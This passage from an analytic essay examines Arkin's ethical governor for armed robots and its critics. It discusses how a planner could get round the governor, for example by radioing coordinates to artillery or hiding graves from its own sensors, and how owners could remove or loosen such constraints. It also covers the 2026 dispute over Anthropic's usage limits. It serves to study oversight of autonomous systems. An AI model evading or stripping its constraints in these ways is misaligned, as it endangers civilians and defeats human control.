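| Radio the soldiers' position to an artillery battery | Nothing | Depends on who fires, and what they know |

The fourth plan works only if the cemetery is missing from the mission's map, and good maps would prevent it.

Some of these plans serve the law's purpose and others defeat it, because a rule's logical form can differ from its purpose. The cultural rule exists to protect places like cemeteries, and its logical form is a rough test for whether one is in danger. Lawful replanning removes the danger, for example by waiting for the soldiers to leave, so the test result changes because the situation has changed. Evasion leaves the danger in place and changes only the test result, for example by hiding the graves from the robot's own sensors, or moves the attack to a place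 where no test takes place.

The radio message could be ordinary reconnaissance or a way around the governor. Armies use drones to find targets for other weapons, and Arkin's helicopter can continue reconnaissance after the adaptor has disabled its last weapon. If the drone reports that the soldiers are at a funeral, and an officer at the battery applies the same law, nobody has evaded the governor. If the message gives only coordinates and the battery fires on them automatically, the attack that the governor blocked goes ahead.

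The low pass over the crowd is the hardest to classify. It protects the graves, which is all the cultural rule requires. A military lawyer would want to know how many of the people running were civilians, but the governor could not check this until the moment of the shot, because a low pass isn't a lethal command. The governor evaluates only the last step of a plan, not the earlier steps that made that step acceptable.

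### Closing the channel

One response is to send the constraint's name to the commander and tell the planner only that the governor blocked the shot. This would make lawful replanning worse. A robot that fails the certainty test should move closer for a better look, while a robot that fails the cultural rule should wait or leave, and a planner that doesn't know which constraint blocked the shot will often do the wrong thing. A strong planner could also soon work out the rule from a series of refusals.

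Designers could instead have the governor treat a message that passes target coordinates to another weapon as a lethal command and apply the cemetery rule to it. Banning all reports of target coordinates would make the robot useless for reconnaissance, but a narrower ban might allow reports to people and block those sent directly to machines that fire.

A more thorough change would give the planner the constraints before it starts planning. *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) builds on processing steps that Wray and colleagues had programmed in Soar, a long-established software architecture for intelligent agents. People state the constraints explicitly, and the program stores them in its long-term knowledge, where they can shape the goals it forms. The work is at an early stage and uses "placeholder" solutions for each main step. On Arkin's robot, a planner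 of this kind might never adopt the goal of attacking a funeral, so there would be no refusal to work around. But if it used the constraints only to reject plans that broke their logical form, the low pass over the mourners would remain an option.

A simpler answer for a robot as narrow as Arkin's is to give the planner a short list of permitted responses to a refusal: resume the route, wait, look again, or ask the operator. Engineers could examine each of these in advance. The robot would miss some clever lawful attacks, but I think most commanders could accept that.

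### The complaint that the governor learns too little

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticized the governor for not learning, not consulting other autonomous machines, and relying on people to adjust it. He argued that there are more situations in the world than programs to handle them, so the governor would probably have too few constraints. He expected it to become a "functionality choke" that stopped many legitimate attacks and left the weapon useless to an army. He also disliked the delay that any extra check adds to combat decisions.

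Musandu's point about missing constraints is half right. In Arkin's governor, a missing obligation blocks a lawful attack, because the robot may fire only when an order calls for it. A missing prohibition lets an unlawful attack through. Musandu worried about blocked attacks, but a missing prohibition is much worse for civilians. Arkin meant the robot to err on the side of holding fire, so he would probably accept that it sometimes blocks a lawful attack.

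Musandu also claimed that Arkin's robot can't learn of its own violations once it has acted, but this overlooks the adaptor's damage check after each strike. His claim is more plausible if he means that the robot never learns why a strike went wrong, since the adaptor only takes weapons away.

Musandu's own proposal is closer to Arkin's than his criticism suggests. The weapon would assemble a "codified key" from a target's characteristics, such as its position, movement and markings, and the key would trigger one of several switching rules that permit or prevent an attack. Musandu accepted unsupervised learning, in which a machine finds patterns in unlabeled data, only for constraining or inspecting lethal actions. He thought a weapon that used it to start attacks would be self-willed. New methods of constraint would be introduced during servicing, much as Arkin wanted changes to wait until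 the robot returned from its mission.

Two features of Arkin's proposal seem to conflict with this caution. The first is a switching rule he called "Gotcha", which lets a weapon attack after it has learned by observation that a target is hostile. That seems to let learning trigger an attack, unless he meant a more supervised kind of learning. The second is that his weapons would swap tasks, with one robot calling in another that carries more suitable arms. This is useful in battle, but it makes the radio plan from the cemetery a standard procedure, and it is safe only if each robot that accepts a task runs its own checks.

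Learning that can only tighten the rules may in time forbid nearly everything, which is the problem Musandu complained of. Someone then has to remove some of the prohibitions, and both Arkin and Musandu would leave that to people.

Arkin prefers readable rules partly because people can spot problems in them. He told Weng that deontic logic is more transparent than deep learning, because a system that uses it can explain its reasoning to a person, while a neural network may give good results without an explanation. He called deontic logic just one approach, and the governor's simpler logic has the same advantage. An operator who can read a rule can also see when it is too strict. The drawback is that a strong planner can use a readable reason as well as a commander can.

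The software agents in Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* are a possible compromise between Arkin's ban on learning in service and Musandu's demand for it. They adapt while working but have to pass a formal check after every change. Each agent's plan is a finite-state automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving from one to another. Before the agent starts, a verifier proves that the plan satisfies the critical constraints. The agent then alters its plan by small, evolution-like changes. The verifier checks the plan again after each change, and the agent repairs it if a constraint fails. Formal checks are slow, and most of Gordon's effort went into making the repeated ones faster.

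On an armed drone, this would allow useful changes, such as a better search pattern, and reject any that broke a stated rule. It would work only for plans simple enough to verify, which excludes large neural networks. It would also let the robot change in mid-flight, which Arkin's ban prevents. The operator accepts responsibility for the robot as it is before the mission, and he would never have seen the change, even if it passed every check.

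## The view that the governor fails at recognition and judgement

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought Arkin's governor would fail even with its code intact, because it had no way of perceiving the battlefield it reasoned about. Others doubted that written rules could replace a commander's legal judgment, or asked who would take the blame for a wrongful death. The critics who wrote most about the governor did not expect a robot to rewrite it, and most of their objections would apply just as well if nobody, including the robot, could alter it.

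### Telling civilians from fighters

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey argued that robots lack three things they would need to tell civilians from fighters. The first is adequate sensing. Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but not much else, and British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. The second is a legal definition of a civilian that is precise enough to program. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The third is the common-sense reasoning and battlefield awareness that soldiers use when other evidence is unclear. Sharkey suspected that no computer could ever match people at this, though he accepted that as a scientist he couldn't rule it out.

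The point about sensing describes the technology of 2012, and better cameras and software can weaken it. One reply to the point about definitions is that a neural network can learn a distinction that nobody can write down, as Matthias had noted in 2004. But somebody still has to label the examples it learns from, and a person's status in war depends more on what he is doing than on how he looks. A farmer who picks up a rifle and joins an ambush is a lawful target while he fights, but not the next day, when he is back in his field in the same clothes. Recognizing the difference takes some understanding of what people are doing and why, which is Sharkey's last point and the hardest to answer.

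Sharkey called the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it depended entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. He also wrote that it had no inference engine. That is unfair, because the prototype's constraint interpreter is a simple inference engine, but its inferences relied on target identities that Arkin's team had supplied as facts.

A back-end system can still be useful. Sharkey's example of a weapon that discriminates badly is the Israeli Harpy. It circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source unless its database lists the radar as friendly. It can't tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school. A governor with a rule against hitting schools would stop the dive if the school was on its map, but a new school might not be.

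Arkin conceded much of this. He had already listed target discrimination among his unsolved problems, and in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) he described his team's work as "baby-steps". He saw no fundamental scientific barrier, however, and pointed out that submarines and supersonic aircraft had also once seemed impossible. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2014), his slides for a defense industry meeting, still lists both discrimination and recognizing surrender as open research questions. The governor's step for reclassifying a surrendering enemy therefore still lacked a reliable input.

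Arkin's slides include, among his reasons for optimism, glasses for the Brazilian police that could supposedly scan 400 faces a second from up to 50 yards away. Such glasses match faces against a list of known people, but a soldier usually has to judge a stranger.

### A farmer with the wrong label

The governor's central technical limit is that its guarantee is conditional:

if every statement on the evidence blackboard is true, every shot that the governor approves satisfies its constraints

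Nothing in the governor establishes the first half. Suppose a drone has orders to attack enemy fighters inside a marked zone, and a farmer is walking along an empty road there with a hoe on his shoulder. The perception system labels him a combatant with a certainty of 0.93, above the threshold of 0.9. An operator has accepted the mission, so the controller's proposal to attack goes to the governor.

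| Check | What the robot's software has to work with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Combatant", 0.93 against a threshold of 0.9 | Pass |
| Prohibitions | Inside the zone, no protected building nearby, no sign of surrender or wounds | None applies |
| Obligations | An order to attack enemy fighters in the zone | One applies |
| Collateral damage | One enemy fighter killed, no civilians harmed | Permitted at every level of necessity |
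| Adaptor's check after the shot | One dead combatant, as predicted | No guilt added |

The robot kills the farmer even though every step of its logic is correct. The wrong label made the proportionality check easier to pass, because the estimator counted the farmer as an enemy casualty and so predicted no civilian harm. The adaptor then used the same mistaken label, so the robot would keep all its weapons unless somebody on the ground found out who he was.

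Raising the threshold helps less than one might expect, because the certainty figure depends on where the perception system learned its trade. Suppose it learned from pictures in which half the people were fighters, and its certainties were accurate for that mixture. In a place with a different mixture, and if people there otherwise look as they did in the pictures, the true odds are:

odds that the person is a fighter = λ / (1 − λ) × (fighters ÷ civilians in that place)

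The first factor is 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13.3. In a valley where 20 people in every 1,000 are fighters, the odds that the person in the picture is a fighter are 13.3 × 20/980, or about 0.27. That is a probability of 21%, so the person was probably a farmer. On a front line where 900 people in every 1,000 are fighters, the same label on the same picture would be right more than 99% of the time. To be 90% sure in the valley, the commander would need a threshold of about 0.998. Alternatively, the designers could feed in the local share of fighters, if it were known.

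This supports Arkin's view that armies should use such robots only in narrow missions and not against insurgents. In his 2014 slides, he lists guarding a perimeter, such as the Korean demilitarized zone, among the suitable missions. He also suggests dropping leaflets to reduce the chance of meeting civilians, which would directly improve the odds. The same arithmetic applies to a human sniper, so it doesn't prove that a robot would do worse. Arkin and Sharkey both compared robots with soldiers, so they disagreed about something measurable in principle, mission by mission.

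An enemy can also cause wrong labels on purpose. Devitt describes fighters who hide their weapons or travel with a child, and an adversary who intercepts and replaces a tank crew's usually reliable data feed. She expects adversaries to try to give autonomous weapons false information about the world. She also discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which suggests a better test than a threshold. On this account, a combatant knows that a person is a civilian only if she would not have believed it had the person not been a civilian. The drone fails the equivalent test, since it would have labeled the man a combatant whether he carried a rifle or a hoe.

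Devitt suggests a drone that normally confirms targets through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact and has only the camera left. Arkin's governor could enforce this with one more prohibition. That rule would not help if all the sources shared an error, for instance because the operator was looking at the same blurred camera picture.

An enemy who deceives a drone's sensors can cause a result the governor forbids without changing the governor's code, much as a machine that bypasses its own ethical module can. But the deceived drone isn't trying to evade anything, and the deception works even if the drone has no planner.

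### Why proportionality is harder than a table

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a weapon so that it does less harm, and the US military already had software for this, known as bugsplat. The hard problem is to decide whether the attack is worth making. If a target stands near a school with 200 children in it, the software may find a bomb that kills only 50 of them, but it can't determine for the commander whether 50 is too many.

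Arkin's governor addresses the easy problem by searching for a release point. It also gives an answer to the hard one, because its table of necessity and damage can reject every weapon, but that answer comes from the people who filled in the table and rated the target.

The rating can go out of date within hours. Suppose a drone takes off at dawn to destroy a bridge that an enemy column must cross by noon to reach a besieged town, and the planners have rated the bridge a 4. At ten o'clock the column turns onto another road, and the bridge hardly matters any more. The rating on board is still 4, so the governor will still allow medium harm to the people who live beside the bridge. A human pilot who heard about the column might ask whether the attack was still on. To do the same, the drone would need information about why the bridge mattered. That depends on the commander's plan and on what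 the enemy can do instead, which no sensor measures. Sharkey added that a strike may damage the military effort by turning local people against it.

Even with a perfectly current rating, the software would need limits on how many deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the law doesn't set them. A machine can apply whatever limits people give it, probably more consistently than a tired officer would. Investigators can check a label afterwards, for example by finding out whether a man was a farmer, but they can't check the limits that way. If two experienced commanders disagree about whether two deaths were excessive, later discoveries may not settle it. Outside the extreme cases, engineers therefore lack agreed right answers to train or test a program on.

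*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020), a survey of attempts to program ethical behavior, concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference that proportionality requires. Arkin's slides list the assessment of military necessity in the field and benchmarks for ethical machines as open questions. Arkin could fall back on having people set the rating and on choosing missions with few civilians nearby, where the table would seldom affect the decision.

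This criticism is separate from the self-modification objection, but solving it could strengthen that objection. A robot that revised its own necessity ratings could lower the bridge's rating to 1 when the column turned away. It could also raise a rating, which would increase the harm that the governor permits. If its planner scored missions by targets destroyed, raising ratings would improve the score. A fixed rating is crude, but it prevents the robot from making that change.

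### Human legal judgment

The philosopher Peter Asaro doubted that the law of armed conflict could be programmed. Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman quote him in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) calling it a "menagerie" of conventions, treaties and domestic laws. Rules of engagement add political and public relations concerns, and they often seem vague to soldiers on the ground because what the soldiers see doesn't fit the lawyers' distinctions.

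Arkin thought the material much clearer than that, so his team chose simple logic. In the interview with Weng that Robohub published, he called it "so explicit in many cases". Both men can be right, since many cases are not all cases. Arkin would rather hold fire in the unclear ones, and a program can do that if it recognizes them. His governor can recognize them only by its certainty threshold and whatever prohibitions people thought to include.

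Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made the same complaint. A soldier has to understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and Human Rights Watch thought a robot could not do this. Its example was a woman running toward a checkpoint, who may be fleeing from something or attacking. Human Rights Watch considered compliance mechanisms for robots and found them insufficient for this reason. It also expected autonomous weapons to breach the Martens Clause, which protects people in cases the treaties don't cover by appealing to the "dictates of public conscience".

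An even harder case is one where the person's intentions are clear. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, in which a little Afghan girl herding goats circled Scharre's team of snipers and reported their position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, though Devitt notes that the law might have allowed a weapon to do so. Arkin's governor might approve the shot even if she were labelled correctly and it applied its rules correctly. A prohibition on attacking children would prevent this only if someone had loaded it before the mission.

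Arkin replied that a robot need not have all of a human's moral faculties to follow the law better than soldiers do. It needs only what he called "bounded morality", enough for a narrow situation. He accused Human Rights Watch of inconsistency, because it had treated using precision-guided weapons in cities as a moral imperative, and he thought autonomous weapons might amount to mobile versions of these. The comparison holds for accuracy but not for the choice of target, which was Human Rights Watch's concern, because a person still picks the building that a guided bomb hits.

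Arkin answered the Martens Clause objection by saying that lawyers have no accepted interpretation of the clause and that the public conscience would be difficult to measure. This is true, but his own project had made a small attempt to measure it. Most respondents to its survey objected to killing by an autonomous robot even when the killing was lawful. This supports Human Rights Watch's position, though the evidence is limited because the sample was self-selected. Arkin opposed a ban as premature and supported a moratorium until the weapons could meet international standards.

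Asaro and Human Rights Watch would object even to a robot that obeyed its rules perfectly, so their argument does not assume that it would resist them.

### Guilt, compassion and other labels

Sharkey thought that part of the governor's appeal came from its vocabulary. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had complained that AI researchers gave their programs names, such as UNDERSTAND, that described what the researchers hoped for. McDermott proposed calling such a routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Sharkey and Suchman applied this to Arkin's "guilt", which they thought a neutral writer would call a "weapons disabler". Sharkey compared it to a thermostat that a court has ordered the cruel owner of a care home to install. The thermostat keeps the residents warm, but the court made the ethical decision.

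The renaming test works well on the helicopter that dropped a bomb and killed two people. Its "guilt", renamed G0034, rose to 57.75, and it could no longer use its bombs. The adaptor does the same things under the new name, but we can no longer conclude that the robot regrets anything or will take more care next time. A commander who had heard only the word "guilt" might well assume both.

Arkin and colleagues had already written that the guilt in their system was only a variable, which answers part of the charge. But Arkin claimed, in a passage Sharkey quotes, that a robot obliged to follow the laws of war "does exhibit compassion". Sharkey replied that, by that reasoning, his refrigerator was compassionate because it had never kept food from his children. He was less accurate about the mechanism, describing the guilt total as dependent on human input and leaving out the robot's own damage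 check.

Two other writers took guilt more seriously. LaGrandeur (2015), in *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, objected that guilt works only after an atrocity, and that few battlefield situations are similar enough for the lesson to carry over. He also wrongly described guilt in Arkin's system as a true-or-false variable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends "machine guilt" as the functional counterpart of the human emotion, an internal state that prompts a robot to revise its representations after a mistake. Arkin's adaptor would not qualify, because it does not revise representations.

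Asaro had raised a related worry in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), warning philosophers that others could use their work to justify a terrible new weapon. The phrase "ethical governor" is easy to use in this way, because a minister who hears it may think that engineers have solved the ethical problem.

Sharkey's argument against describing robots in human terms also applies to careless versions of the self-modification objection. If Arkin's robot is just a more complex thermostat, it can't feel guilt or want to be free of the governor. Sharkey blamed science fiction for the idea that robots have desires, and imagining Arkin's drone plotting against its governor is the same mistake as imagining that it feels sorry. But if a machine's planner searches for ways to reach a goal, "obstacle" and "gain" literally describe its computation.

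### Whether a governor gives moral control

Matthias, whose 2004 argument concerned learning machines, later called the governor metaphor dangerously misleading in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast will wreck itself, but the operator of an armed robot may want to take a shot that the governor forbids. Matthias thought this conflict of interest made effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. That seems too strong as a general claim, because factories use inspectors and penalties to keep safety guards on machines whose operators would like to work faster. But his argument does show that the governor depends on people who have a reason to want it weaker.

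This is the criticism most like the self-modification objection. In both, a constraint stands between somebody and a goal, but here the robot's owner is the one who wants the constraint removed, and the robot itself can be very simple.

Matthias also argued that morality doesn't consist of correcting deviations from a reference action through negative feedback, and that Arkin's account leaves out conscience and dissent. The feedback objection fits the steam governor better than Arkin's, which checks a proposed shot against rules and allows or blocks it. Only the adaptor in Arkin's design uses feedback from results. The objection about dissent is stronger. Arkin wanted his robots to be able to refuse unethical orders, but the governor refuses an order only when it conflicts with another rule that people have loaded. A soldier can decide that the rule itself is wrong, as Scharre's snipers in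 effect did with the girl.

In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias criticised using rules of engagement as moral guidance. His example was a set of rules from the Kosovo conflict, reprinted in Arkin's book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects, but another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target, and Matthias read this as including airliners. He concluded that contradictory rules can't guide a machine.

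The governor handles this contradiction better than he acknowledged. If the protection of civilian objects is a prohibition and the order to attack aircraft is an obligation, the prohibition takes precedence and the airliner is safe. The danger arises earlier, if the blackboard holds "enemy aircraft, enemy airspace" and nothing about passengers. Then only the obligation applies, and the robot may repeat the mistake of the USS *Vincennes*.

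Matthias's last, political complaint was that military officials write the rules in secret, a few programmers turn them into code that neither the public nor the enemy can read, and the military has no interest in whether the moral part works. He wanted independent outsiders to design these modules and the public to be able to inspect them. Publishing everything would let fighters exploit the rules, for example by gathering in cemeteries if they knew that the robot never fires near them. Letting independent inspectors read the code instead would avoid most of this problem. In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman similarly extends "meaningful human control" from military operations to democratic governance.

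Matthias also said it was no wonder that Arkin reported successes, since the US Army had paid for the research. The funding is a fair reason to check the results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### Who answers for the farmer

Arkin built the responsibility advisor to meet Robert Sparrow's objection that nobody can be blamed for what the machine does. Sparrow argued that the programmer could not foresee its actions, the commander did not control them, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sharkey added the manufacturer and the officials who chose to deploy the weapon to the list of candidates for blame, and noted that any of those listed might claim that somebody had tampered with it.

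Arkin argued in 2013 that robots have no moral agency, so a human being must always bear responsibility for what they do, as with other weapons. He would hold scientists and industrialists to account as well as commanders and soldiers. This is convincing when somebody knowingly sends the robot where it can't work. But in the farmer's case, the operator accepted a lawful order, the commander set a threshold that sounded strict, and the engineers trained a perception system that passed its tests. The advisor's log would show that the operator had accepted the mission, but not that he had done anything wrong, and he might reasonably feel that he had taken responsibility for somebody else's error.

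Armies already have to assign blame when a bomb's guidance fails, and investigators then look for negligence in testing or maintenance. If the engineers never checked how the label performs where fighters are rare, the fault is theirs. Sparrow's argument has more force against a machine that has changed through its own experience, so that no test before the mission could have revealed the error. That assumption brings it near the self-modification objection, but Sparrow's argument is about blame and would hold even if the machine never tried to escape a constraint. The argument is much weaker against Arkin's prototype, whose ethical rules stay fixed during a mission.

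Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, denied that responsibility is the crucial moral question and defended the use of lethal robots on Sparrow's own just-war assumptions. Müller also argued against a ban in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, but asked for special standards of reliability for distinction and proportionality, and for legal standards for allocating responsibility. An army could write a standard for distinction now, for example that the robot must mislabel no more civilians than trained soldiers do on the same mission in the same kind of place. A standard for proportionality would first need commanders and lawyers to agree on the right answers.

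## The view that people will remove or loosen the constraints

Yudkowsky and Omohundro feared that a very capable machine would remove or loosen its own constraints. An army that owns Arkin's robot could easily do this to the robot, even if the robot plans nothing. The army's commanders know which attacks the governor blocks and may gain from one of them, and its engineers can edit the software.

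The easiest way to avoid the governor's constraints is never to install it, since a robot can fly and attack without it. A commander sees the governor's drawbacks, such as a convoy that got away, but rarely learns of the family that survived because the robot held fire. Leaving the governor out is therefore an obvious way for a buyer on a tight budget to save money, even if he has no wish to break the law. A buyer who already has the governor can switch it off or rewrite its rules.

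In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) called the intentional misuse of AI systems an "often overlooked" possibility. Their group included Matthias, Yampolskiy and the roboticist Alan Winfield. Winfield had recently tested how hard it is to make an ethical robot unethical.

### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, imagined a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball in a swindler's shell game and stops its owner from betting on the wrong one. They staged a simpler version with two small humanoid Nao robots and two marked spots on the floor that served as buttons, one correct and one incorrect. A red robot played the human, who chooses a button without knowing which is correct. A blue robot played the assistant, which knew the answer.

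About once a second, software called the Ethical Layer worked out from the red robot's direction which button it was approaching. It then simulated five options for the blue robot: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. The simulation assumed that the human would follow any advice. The software scored where each robot would end up with this formula:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

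Here d is the robot's final distance from the incorrect button. A robot standing on that button scores about 0.08, and one a meter away scores almost 1. If the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2, the software made the blue robot carry out the best one. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line that determines whose score counts:

| Version | Score it maximizes | Human heads for the wrong button | Human heads for the right button |
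|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Waves its arms and points out the right one | Does not interfere |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes to the right button itself | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Does nothing | Points to the wrong one |

The aggressive robot never went to the right button itself, because its own winnings no longer counted. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that the abilities a robot needs to help people also let it harm them, and that without legislation, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of malpractice.

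The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. The researchers knew which line to change because they had written the software. A stranger with only the finished program would have a harder time. A manufacturer who wants a cheating robot can also build one from scratch. Ethical robots add to the danger mainly if prediction software spreads with them to people who couldn't have made it.

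Most of Arkin's governor only blocks shots, so deleting a prohibition makes the robot more dangerous but doesn't make it seek out victims. The collateral damage estimator is an exception because it searches for the least harmful release point. A programmer who reversed the search would have a tool for finding the deadliest one. The prohibitions would still protect hospitals, and the necessity table would usually reject that release point unless someone also raised the target's rating to 5.

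Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules against a secure server and disabling any robot that failed the check. They doubted that this would stop determined designers or hackers. An army would probably run the server itself, so it could change the rules there too.

### Ethics in the operating system

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who work on machine reasoning at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, wanted to make ethical controls harder to remove. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), they imagined terrorists stealing a NATO robot with excellent ethical controls. The thieves can discard the controls because they are ordinary programs running on top of the operating system, the basic software that connects programs to the hardware. They compared this to the speed limiters in many cars, which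 owners can disable with instructions from the internet and still drive the car normally. Arkin's governor is vulnerable to removal in the same way.

Their solution was an "ethical substrate" in every robot's operating system, between all the higher-level programs and the sensors and actuators. The substrate would have to approve any action that a program planned and, ideally, any change to the software, such as adding, updating or deleting a module.

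The researchers demonstrated the idea with a care robot whose patient needs money. One module obliges the robot to take care of the patient's needs. Another records that he needs money and that the robot has no legal way to earn any. The robot's stored knowledge also includes the facts that it must have money to give money and that its only other source is selling drugs, which is illegal. The robot's designers have forbidden illegal acts. Checking each module separately finds nothing wrong. But when the researchers combined all these statements, a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) derived the contradiction that the robot was obliged to do something forbidden. The substrate could then reject the new module or repair the conflict.

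On an armed robot, this could catch honest mistakes, such as a new targeting module that conflicts with a prohibition stored elsewhere. It would also stop a thief who can only install and delete programs. A more skilled thief could replace the operating system or connect the weapons to another computer, but would then have to rewrite whatever flight and targeting software depended on the original. The more of the robot's useful functions depend on the substrate, the more work it takes to remove.

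None of this stops an owner who controls the design. An army can order a version without the substrate, or keep the substrate and change its rules. If the rules permit an attack on anyone inside a zone, the substrate will allow the attack and still be working correctly. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* describes the substrate as an immutable part of the robot that nobody can remove or modify. A definition can easily stipulate this, but in a real robot somebody has to write the first version and decide who may issue corrections. If nobody could change the substrate, any badly worded rule in it would be permanent.

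Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admitted that their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of military or healthcare robots. The system they were building uses its ethical reasoning only when it classifies a situation as ethically charged, so it fails their own requirement that every action pass through that reasoning. They also noted that very few people have the training to prove such software correct.

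### Overrides that leave a record

Arkin's safeguards suit an army that wants to follow the law and worries that some of its soldiers won't. He told Communications of the ACM that a military might want to follow the law to avoid war crimes charges, damage to soldiers' morale and growing hostility among local people. These reasons partly answer Matthias, who thought that a robot's operators would always have an interest in weakening its governor, because an army can have an interest in restraint even when an officer wants to take a particular shot.

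Arkin and colleagues argued that operators would think harder about an override, which needs two people's approval, if they knew that a message about it would go to military lawyers immediately. If p is the chance of punishment, C its cost to the soldier and B what he gains from the shot, the threat deters him when

p × C > B

A record that nobody can lose unnoticed raises p, and the soldier's written acceptance of the mission makes it harder for him to claim that he didn't know the rules. This is a good argument for a soldier acting alone, though the laboratory never tested it.

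If a commander or a government wants the illegal attack, the soldier's chance of being punished for it may be close to zero, and the soldier may be punished for refusing. The second key needed for an override should ideally belong to the operator's immediate superior, who may be the person who gave the order, and the lawyers work for the same government. The 2009 design also included sending a copy to international authorities, which would help more, but the government controls the transmitter. Arkin and colleagues called establishing responsibility for war crimes "quite daunting", even through international courts.

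The record would still be useful to a later government or court, and a soldier who refused an order could point to the constraints that the advisor had listed. But in Arkin and colleagues' design, an override triggers the message, and people can loosen the governor without one. For example, a planner can raise a target's necessity rating from 2 to 5 before takeoff, which permits much more civilian harm without alerting the lawyers.

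Arkin and colleagues paid even less attention to removing the governor altogether. They asked only that the operator be warned of the consequences, and a robot built without a governor would have no overrides to record. They mentioned Asaro's expectation that legal responsibility would compel roboticists to build ethical systems. This could work where courts can hold weapon makers liable, but courts are least likely to have that power in the states that would most want to remove the governor.

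### What became of the governor

Arkin got little feedback on the project from the Defense Department, but its officials kept talking to him, which he thought might mean they wanted the research to continue. The clearest later use of the governor is in healthcare. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine, and describes a 2017 version by Shim and Arkin that monitors the interactions between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Arkin told Robohub that the architecture was meant to be general enough for service robots too. The name also appears in later work, such as *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026), which is about robots that handle objects.

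The US military has continued to study related ideas. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from the Naval Postgraduate School and the arms maker Raytheon. Planners write a mission as a chart of goals, and each goal can end in success, failure or an approaching breach of an ethical constraint. An approaching breach can send the robot to a different goal or make it consult a human commander before using lethal force. Before launch, software tries to prove that no path through the chart breaks a constraint.

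This method covers more than Arkin's governor, which examines only the final command to fire. But it assumes that the robot can recognize an approaching breach, much as Arkin's tests assumed that the drone could identify its targets. The planners write the mission and its constraints, so the proof can't protect anyone from planners who write bad constraints. Brutzman and colleagues cited earlier sea trials of underwater vehicles but did not report any armed robot in service that uses the method.

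Armies seldom publish their weapons' software, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them has fielded a component like the governor.

### A supplier's limits and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government openly pressed Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to lift its limits on military use. The limits were contract terms rather than a governor inside a weapon, and they excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

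Secretary Pete Hegseth had set out the government's policy in a January memorandum on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Within 180 days, every contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use". He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment".

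Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memorandum apparently removed a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The memorandum doesn't mention that requirement. It orders officials to align the department's existing AI guidance with its directives, which could lead to the requirement's removal but does not by itself remove anything.

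Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

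The Pentagon described the dispute differently. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman said that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reported that it objected to private companies dictating how the military conducts its operations. The dispute is therefore evidence that the Pentagon rejected a supplier's limits, but not that it wanted weapons with no limits.

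Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, and the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic. The appeals court in Washington called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for this decision, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI, a competitor, had agreed to "any lawful use". A buyer who dislikes one supplier's limits can switch to another supplier instead of tampering with the limits.

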